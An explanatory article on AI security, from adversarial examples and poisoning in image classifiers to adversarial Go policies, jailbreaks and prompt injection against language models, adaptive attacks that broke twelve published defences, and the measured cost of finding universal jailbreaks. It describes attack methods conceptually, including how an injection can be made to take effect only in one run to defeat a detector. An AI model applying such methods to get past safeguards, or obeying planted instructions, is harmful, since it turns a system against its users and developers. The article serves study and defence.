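# Security of AGI systems against adversarial inputs and attacks

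## What did the 2018 review mean by the security of AGI?

The security of an AI system is its ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. An attacker may alter the system's inputs, tamper with the data it learns from, or break into the computers it runs on. Security differs from ordinary reliability because an attacker can seek out rare failures. A system that errs on one input in a million is reliable enough for most purposes when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can search for a bad input and send it repeatedly.

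*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) treats security as a distinct problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The three researchers, at the Australian National University, wanted to provide an accessible, up-to-date collection of references for a newly forming field. They defined an AGI as an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They took their definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, from Hutter's earlier work with Shane Legg. They inferred that when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically win. They were worried there about an AGI prevailing over people, whereas security concerns the reverse case, in which a person defeats an AGI, perhaps with modest means.

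The review sorts the field's research agendas into seven clusters of problems. One is security, the problem of designing AGIs that are "robust to adversaries and adversarial environments". A security failure requires an attacker, unlike failures in three neighbouring clusters that are easy to confuse with it. Value specification is the problem of giving an AGI the right goals. Corrigibility is the problem of getting a flawed AGI to let its makers repair it. Safe learning is the problem of avoiding fatal mistakes while the system is still in training.

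Everitt and colleagues had little to report on solutions. Their section on security, 5.4, is two paragraphs long. In one, they observe that deep learning is a likely building block for future AGIs, and that small changes to an input can make deep learning systems misclassify it badly. (An input that someone has altered on purpose to cause such an error is an *adversarial example*.) In the other, they describe Reluplex, an algorithm that can prove facts about how a neural network behaves, and which its inventors had applied to networks with 300 nodes in 8 layers. Everitt and colleagues call this a breakthrough. It may have been one mathematically, but a network of 300 nodes is very far from general intelligence.

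The review also describes a stranger kind of attack, which it lists among less obvious problems. Paul Christiano had argued that an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about the world will consider some that contain simulated agents, and that these simulated agents may have reasons to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Everitt and colleagues thought it unclear whether this would be a problem for any practical system.

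### The Berkeley agenda: enclaves, evasion and poisoning

In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues trace the security problem to two research agendas from 2017. One was *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, by Stoica, Song and colleagues, fourteen computer scientists concerned with self-driving cars, cloud computing and banks pooling their fraud data. Everitt and colleagues remarked that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" from it. So the AGI security problem was largely an ordinary engineering problem applied to a more powerful machine.

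Stoica and colleagues distinguished attacks on the integrity of a system's decisions from attacks on the confidentiality of the model or the data it was trained on. An attacker can corrupt decisions by seizing control of the system or just by feeding it doctored inputs. Two of the agenda's nine research topics most directly concern these attacks.

Topic R4 is the *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer in which a program can run without exposing its code or data. The case for enclaves starts from the move to the cloud. In the late 1990s, an organisation ran its software on a single server behind its own firewall. By 2017 it was running AI applications on machines it did not control, possibly shared with competitors, under many layers of other people's software, and a breach in any layer could compromise the application. Intel's SGX, the agenda's main example, enforces the isolation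 in hardware, so that even a compromised operating system cannot read what is inside. It also offers remote attestation, which lets a distant client check that the enclave is running the correct code.

An enclave does not protect against faults in the code it runs. If that code is compromised, it can leak data or corrupt decisions, so Stoica and colleagues wanted to split AI systems so that as little code as possible ran inside the enclave. Enclaves were also hard to use for deep learning in 2017, because they had limited memory and existed only for a few general-purpose processors, while deep learning ran on graphics chips.

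An enclave is different from a "box", which Everitt and colleagues discuss in another part of their review. An enclave protects the AI from thieves and saboteurs, while a box protects outsiders by restricting what the AI can do to the world, for instance by letting it only answer questions. Everitt and colleagues doubted that a box would hold a highly intelligent AGI, though they thought it might be useful for more limited ones. One proposal they list under boxing is to encrypt the AGI so that it can still compute, but only a human with the secret key can read its outputs. This comes close to serving both purposes, since a thief who copied the system without the key would gain very little.

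Topic R5, adversarial learning, divided attacks into two types, a division the field still uses. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker manipulates the inputs that a finished model receives in use. The agenda's example is a stop sign altered so slightly that a person still recognizes it, but a self-driving car classifies it as a yield sign. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data, such as pictures with the wrong labels, so that the model learns the wrong thing. Systems that are regularly retrained on fresh data from untrustworthy sources are especially exposed. Stoica and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and quickly took on "a dark personality" after it began interacting with Twitter users.

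According to the agenda, there were no effective solutions to evasion. For poisoning, it proposed work on recording where each piece of training data came from, so that a system's operators could trace a fraudulent source, remove it, and recompute what the model learned. Evasion can't be repaired afterward in this way, because the damage is done when the car misreads the sign.

Section 5.4 of the review covers only evasion. It omits enclaves, although the review's own definition of security mentions a sandboxed AGI "protected from adversaries". It also omits poisoning. Everitt and colleagues discuss corrupted training data at some length under value specification, but there the AGI itself influences the data that shapes its rewards, to make them easier to maximise. An outsider with the same access would be a security problem, and the review proposes no defence against one.

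### Friend or foe

The other agenda, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), came from the AI company DeepMind, and Everitt was a co-author. It turned eight safety problems into small games on a grid, each simple enough to show one kind of failure clearly. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that bring reward. The usual theory of reinforcement learning does not account for an environment that acts to help or hinder the agent, and the game called "friend or foe" adds one.

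Each round puts the agent in one of three rooms. Every room has two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, the reward's location is random. In the green room, a friend guesses which box the agent will open and puts the reward there. In the red room, a foe puts the reward in the box it thinks the agent is less likely to open. Both base their guesses on the agent's past choices, giving more weight to recent ones.

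Suppose an agent opens the left box 90% of the time. A foe learns this habit and always fills the right box, so the agent finds the reward in only 10% of rounds. An agent that picks at random has no habit for the foe to exploit and finds the reward half the time. A friend keeps filling the left box, so with a friend the habitual agent succeeds in 90% of rounds, while the random agent still succeeds in half. No fixed strategy is best in both rooms, so an agent that does not know which room it is in has to find out whether it is dealing with a friend or a foe.

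Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each room. A2C learned to randomise where it needed to and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. Rainbow did well with the friend, but in the foe's red room it came to rely on the random moves it made during training in order to explore. It walked up to the wall and kept bumping into it until a random move carried it left or right. This worked while random moves were common. By the end of training, only one move in a hundred was random, and half of those went up or down, so in a game limited to 100 steps the agent would more often than not reach neither box.

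Leike and colleagues nonetheless concluded that faulty rewards probably deserved higher priority than problems of this type. An agent that resists the foe collects more reward, so ordinary training already pushes it towards resistance, while an agent with a badly written reward has no such incentive to correct the mistake. This reasoning is sound for the red room, where every successful attack shows up immediately as a missing reward. It is much weaker for the doctored stop sign, because a car's vision system that has finished training gets no signal when it misreads a sign and will misread the next one in the same way.

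Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, worked out the theory behind the game. They replaced the boxes with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers of which exactly one pays out in each round. Left to itself, their machine puts the reward behind lever *z* with probability Q(z), which they set at 0.4 for the first lever and 0.6 for the second. A machine that reacts to its player shifts these odds to

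P(z) ∝ Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)),

where U(z) is the probability that the player pulls lever *z*. The number β sets the machine's attitude. At zero it ignores the player, above zero it moves the reward towards the player's favourite lever, and below zero it moves the reward away. The further β is from zero, the stronger the reaction.

Now take two players who each pull each lever about half the time. One flips a coin every round; the other pulls the first lever 500 times in a row and then the second lever 500 times. The formula gives their expected share of winning rounds:

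| Machine | β | Coin-flipper | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Adversarial | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 50% | 13% |

These players can't be told apart by how often they pulled each lever, yet their results differ widely. The adversarial machine exploits predictability. Choosing at random removes that danger, but the player also loses everything a friendly machine could have given.

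*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reused the gridworlds to test four language models. Each model received the grid as text and was told which moves it could make, but was given no explanation of the rules or rewards. Each played 100 rounds. Out of a maximum of about 40, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 38.4, GPT-5-mini 32.5, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 27.7 and GPT-4.1-mini 22.3. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have followed.

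These high scores probably don't measure resistance to an adversary. Çağatan and Zhao report one score per model with no breakdown by room, so how the models perform in the red room alone is unknown. They describe the other party in the game as possibly cooperative, neutral or adversarial, and the original code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, mixes the three rooms unless the user asks for one in particular. The arithmetic also supports this reading. A reward is worth 50 points, each step deducts one, and the nearest box is four steps away, so a successful round earns about 46 points and a failed one about −4. Flipping a coin against the foe would therefore average 21 points. GPT-5-mini's score implies success in roughly 73% of rounds and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's in roughly 85%, which is more than any fixed habit can achieve against a foe that has learned it. The friendlier rooms most likely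 raised the average, and the foe may also have had too few rounds to learn much.

### Terms for describing an attack

The foe in the red room is unusually easy to describe. It wants the agent to miss the reward, it knows the agent's past choices, it can change only which box is full, and it can keep trying for as many rounds as the game lasts. A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, what it knows, what it can change and what resources it has. A claim that a system is secure means little without one, because a defence that stops a curious teenager may not stop an intelligence service.

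How much the attacker knows about the model matters a great deal. An attacker with *full access* has a copy of the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can calculate how each change to an input will affect the output. An attacker with *query-only access* can only send inputs and see the outputs, like any customer of an online service. Researchers often call these white-box and black-box access. Stealing the weights gives a query-only attacker full access, which connects the Berkeley agenda's discussion of enclaves to its discussion of doctored inputs.

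An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs against the particular defence under test. Friend or foe shows why this matters. The foe gives most weight to recent choices, so an agent that strictly alternates between left and right will beat it every time. After a left, the foe expects another left and fills the right box, which the agent chooses next. Anyone who tested alternation against this foe alone would report a perfect defence, but a foe that knew about the alternation would win every round. The coin-flipper wins only 50% of rounds, but no foe that has to fill one of the boxes before the coin lands can lower that rate.

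The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of tries on which it works, which depends heavily on what counts as a try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others. The success rate is 1% if every attempt counts as a try, but about 63% if a try means up to 100 attempts at the same goal, only one of which needs to succeed.

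## Why do small changes fool neural networks, and can this be prevented?

A neural network that classifies images takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point, and gives a score to every possible label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that networks often give different labels to two pictures that look identical to a person. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a chosen wrong label, and succeeded with every network and picture they tried. They altered a range of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

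The changes had to be chosen carefully, because random noise was much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples also *transferred*, meaning that those made for one network fooled another, even one trained on entirely different pictures. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who can only query the target can build attacks on their own network and then use them on the target.

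### Many small changes add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme complexity of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was closer to simple addition. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Its score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

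Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. In symbols, the change is ε·sign(w). Every input now pushes the score the same way, and the total rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The opposite change, −ε·sign(w), lowers the score by the same amount. With 1,000 inputs, weights that average 0.1 in size and an ε of 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. A picture that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the answer flips from "yes" to "no", though no input has changed by more than 0.01. With ten inputs, the same attack would have lowered the score by only 0.01, so images are vulnerable partly because they contain so many numbers.

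Random noise has little effect because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has a size of exactly 0.1, and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, the score typically moves by only about 0.03.

Neural networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The most common part is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Over a short distance, then, a network behaves much like a linear score. The gradient, which measures how fast the network's error changes as each input changes, takes the place of the weights. This gives the *fast gradient sign method*:

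x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J its error. The attacker calculates the gradient once and takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits, using an ε of 0.25, which leaves black-and-white digits easy to read. The network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

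The success of such a crude method is good evidence for the linear account, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people can't see.

### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that small changes fool neural networks because ordinary training favours any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are *non-robust*, meaning they are useful on normal pictures but a small change can make them indicate the wrong label.

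To test this, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it. They then changed each label to match the mistake. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for random guessing. The invisible patterns that had made the first network classify dogs as cats evidently helped the new one recognise real cats.

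Faint traces of visible features could have contributed to that score. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues always moved a given class to the same wrong label, so anything the new network learned from visible features would lower its test score. The network still scored 43.7%, which is a stronger result than the first despite the lower number.

The idea also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures pick up similar fragile patterns. But it doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had built some that use no such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

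A newer explanation is that networks confidently assign far too many images to each class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with at least 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so images can vary in that many independent directions. Natural pictures of a given class vary in roughly 20 of them, but the network's "cat" set varied in about 3,060, and most of its members look like noise to a person. A set that large fills nearly the whole space of images, so any picture of a dog lies very close to an image the network confidently labels a cat.

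Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, as their explanation predicts. This is a correlation, and they derived the link using a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. Even the most robust networks were far from the figure for humans.

### Training on attacks

An obvious defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, the error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained against one-step attacks had no resistance to attacks that took several steps.

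They restated the goal of *adversarial training* as a contest between attacker and defender:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 on each number in the picture. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding, for a picture x with correct label y, the permitted change δ that makes the network's error L as large as possible. E averages this worst-case error over all pictures. The outer minimum is the defender's task of choosing weights θ that make the average as low as possible. If the average reached zero, no permitted change could fool the network.

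Mądry and colleagues could only approximate the inner maximum, using a method called projected gradient descent. It takes a small fast-gradient-sign step, resets any pixel value that has passed the limit to the limit, and repeats. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture and kept reaching nearly the same error. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. On CIFAR-10, their trained network classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried, whereas ordinary networks typically score about zero.

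Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with this method, as one would expect if some of the fragile patterns carry real information. The method also needs larger networks, and some small ones gave every picture the same label. It takes more computing power because every training step includes an attack. With the usual ten-step attack, a training step takes nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The protection applies mainly to the kind of change in S, so a network trained to resist small changes to every number may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

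### How other defences fell

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access. Seven worked by disrupting the gradient, which stopped the standard attacks from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them.

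Athalye and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to get around this. Some defences passed the picture through a filter that had no usable gradient. Such a filter leaves a picture almost unchanged, so the attackers ran it as normal but calculated the gradient as if it were absent. For defences that altered the picture at random before classifying it, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9% when used alone, and partly broke the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood the attacks, with 47% accuracy.

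The broken defences worked only until an attacker took them into account, like the alternating agent in the friend-or-foe game. Athalye and colleagues listed some signs that the attack used to test a defence is probably faulty. One is that an attacker with full access does worse than one who can only send queries. Another is that an attacker allowed to change a picture without limit sometimes fails.

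Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every entry. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under those attacks. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small images, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs.

| Benchmark | Largest change allowed | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
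|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the field may have better results than these. The listed results are also upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. The leaderboard's best defence on CIFAR-10 still fails on a quarter of the pictures, more than a decade after the problem was discovered.

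Larger-scale training alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power, and predicted that on CIFAR-10 it would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading AI chips. In a small study, they showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also score only about 90% under attack. In roughly a tenth of cases, the supposedly small change had altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a network could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by labelling some pictures wrongly.

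### Proving that no attack exists

Verification aims to prove that no attack of a given kind exists, whereas testing can show only that the attacks tried have failed. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented the verifier that Everitt and colleagues called a breakthrough. They applied it to 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network took five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, such as "strong left". Each had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

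To prove that a network never does something, Reluplex searches for an input that makes it do so. If the network were linear, this would be easy, because a standard algorithm called simplex can determine whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. ReLUs make the network nonlinear. Each is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the problem is linear again, but 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

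Reluplex splits the problem into cases only when it must. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to be wrong for the input. Simplex looks for a solution to the linear conditions, and Reluplex then repairs the ReLUs whose outputs are wrong. It splits only after it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, trying that ReLU as on and then as off.

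It also tracks the upper and lower limits of each number, which often show whether a ReLU is on or off without a split. Suppose a ReLU receives 2a − b, where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. Its input is at least 1, so the ReLU is always on. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, they could settle the rest from these limits alone.

Reluplex proved, for instance, that a network would always advise "strong right" when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. It also found an input for which one network gave advice that contradicted the table of correct advice the network was meant to replace. It ran out of time on some questions. It could also check resistance to adversarial examples, but usually only around one input at a time. For one input, it took 6 seconds to rule out adversarial examples within a distance of 0.01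 and about four hours within 0.1. The program rounded its numbers to save time, so its results fell slightly short of strict mathematical proof.

Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete. If a method solved every case in polynomial time, meaning its running time grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, it could be used to solve thousands of other hard problems in polynomial time too. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The result concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier.

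Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a common type for images. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that relies heavily on calculating upper and lower limits, report that it can handle image networks with millions of weights, but large language models are still thousands of times bigger. A more serious obstacle than size may be that a verifier needs an exact statement of what to prove. Researchers can write "the advice is never 'strong left'" as a condition on a few numbers, but nobody knows how to do that for "the model never helps a criminal."

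### Do tiny changes matter?

Most of this work assumes that the attacker can make only tiny changes. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers face such a limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer can send any message that gets through the filter and still sells the product, whether or not it resembles an earlier one. An attacker may not have to alter anything if they can find an ordinary input that the system already gets wrong.

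Withstanding every tiny change does not show that a network is secure, because it may still be easy to fool in other ways. The usual reply is that tiny changes make a good minimum test. A system that fails it is also unsafe against an attacker who can do anything, since that attacker can make tiny changes too. Bartoldson and colleagues find it worrying that even a toy problem like CIFAR-10 has no strong defence, because larger systems may be harder to protect. Salvatore and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a warm-up for the broader problem of making AI systems behave as people intend over a vast range of inputs.

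### Beating a superhuman Go program

Attacks can be tested in the board game Go without an artificial limit on the attacker, who may play any legal move. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program learned from its wins and losses against a fixed copy of KataGo, and eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength.

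Human amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. Its main trick was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

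This weakens Leike and colleagues' argument that ordinary training already pushes an agent to resist an adversary. KataGo faced an opponent in every training game and was penalized for every mistake that opponent exploited. But the opponent was a copy of KataGo, so it had the same blind spot and never learned to exploit it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. The researchers then trained KataGo against a series of attackers, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and an attacker won 78%. Some of these versions stopped the attacks they had been trained against, but most of the successful new attacks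 were variations on the same ring.

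## Can language models be stopped from obeying an attacker?

An attacker playing Go can only make legal moves, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accepts any text. Many models now also work as *agents*, which can take actions such as sending emails or running programs.

People attack language models in two main ways. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to do something its developer trained or built it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants text in something the model will read, and the text makes the model act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks usually concern content that endangers the public, while injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their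 files.

### Why both attacks work

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many examples and rewarding it for turning them down. The model learns a general pattern from these examples, but the pattern may not cover a request in an unusual form. A jailbreak changes the form of a harmful request so that it keeps its meaning but no longer resembles the training examples.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques for getting a model to obey an attacker, most of them adapted from published research and internet forums. Of these, 23 wrap the request in something else, such as a story, and 21 add supporting material, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and the last six are follow-up messages. Even with some restrictions, attackers can combine these techniques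 in over 100 million ways, too many for any developer to train a model on them all.

Prompt injection is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model opens all reach it as a single stream of text. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model has to learn from examples what the markers mean, and it may still act on an instruction it finds in a document. Programmers largely fixed a similar flaw in database software by sending commands and data separately, but ordinary language models have no separate channel for data.

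An attacker's planted text can be in any document, support ticket or web page that an agent retrieves, as Salbego (2026) explains in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

### Twelve defences that failed

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tailored attacks to 12 recent defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Athalye and colleagues had earlier done the same with defences for image classifiers.

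They used four kinds of attack. Three are automated: a program proposes some attacks, scores them, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The gradient method estimates how a change of wording will affect the model's output. It is much less reliable for text than for images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. In the reinforcement learning method, a second language model writes the attacks and learns from its successes. The search method keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the most promising ones. The fourth kind of attack came from an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

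A defence called Spotlighting puts special marks around trusted text and instructs the model to pay extra attention to what is inside them. Attackers succeeded as little as 1% of the time with a fixed set of known injections, but more than 95% of the time with the search method. People in the contest found 265 injections that worked. Spotlighting's instruction is only text in the same stream as the attacker's, so an attacker can word an injection to make the planted task look like part of the user's.

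The other defences did little better:

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
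| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

MELON, one of these defences, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the material must be causing it. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. The rate rose because the attacker could then write the planted instructions to take effect only in the first run.

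Training on known attacks failed here, much as training on one-step attacks had with images. But people are still very good at breaking language models, whereas simple programs break image defences better than any person can. On a selection of the tasks, the search method succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants succeeded every time. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat it.

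Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests let them see a detector's confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not study how hard it was. Developers also need to know how hard a defence is to break, because a safeguard that takes months to defeat will stop most criminals.

### Layers of safeguards

The developers of leading models use several safeguards at once. They train the model to refuse. Separate models called *classifiers* check the user's input and the model's output, and can block either. Developers also search past conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar combination that also includes running models in closed-off test environments.

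If three layers of defence each independently missed one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three. Timm and colleagues compare this to an aeroplane that can land with one engine out. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because an attacker looks for an input that every layer misses, while nobody is trying to make all the engines fail together. Nasr and colleagues could get through even when several detectors were combined. Layers do make the attacker's search longer, and with monitoring, each failed attempt may expose the attacker.

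Anthropic added another layer of protection to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier detects a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user still gets a reply, and an attacker who gets past the weaker model's refusals gains less than they would from Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, though the classifier sometimes flags harmless requests. Anthropic also offers the same model with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

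Some false alarms are deliberate. A program's owner and an attacker may use identical wording to ask a model to find a weakness in the program. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, despite a wide margin.

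Safeguards can have unexpected side effects. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. paddo also reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the weaker fallback model. Passing a request to an older model limits what a jailbreak can yield, but it may also give the attacker an easier target.

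A fair measure of safeguards has to count refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, with how reliably it answers harmless ones.

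### How much does it cost to break a model?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to defeat them. It looks for *universal jailbreaks*, reusable methods that work on most harmful requests of a certain kind. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had broken every model it had tried. The team needed about 10 minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

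Protection was very uneven. An attacker could need five hours to get help with biological weapons from a model, but only ten minutes to get other harmful content from the same model. Breaking companies' latest models took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributed the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. In a contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack.

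Hours are a rough measure because they depend on who is attacking. Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tried to measure the same thing in dollars. In July 2026, they tested models with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They built 1,000 random combinations of their 67 techniques, and an experienced attacker put together 500 more. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set.

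| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations an expert chose worked, compared with about 6% of random ones. The real rates are probably somewhat higher, because Timm and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against human judgements and found that it had missed nearly a quarter of successful jailbreaks.

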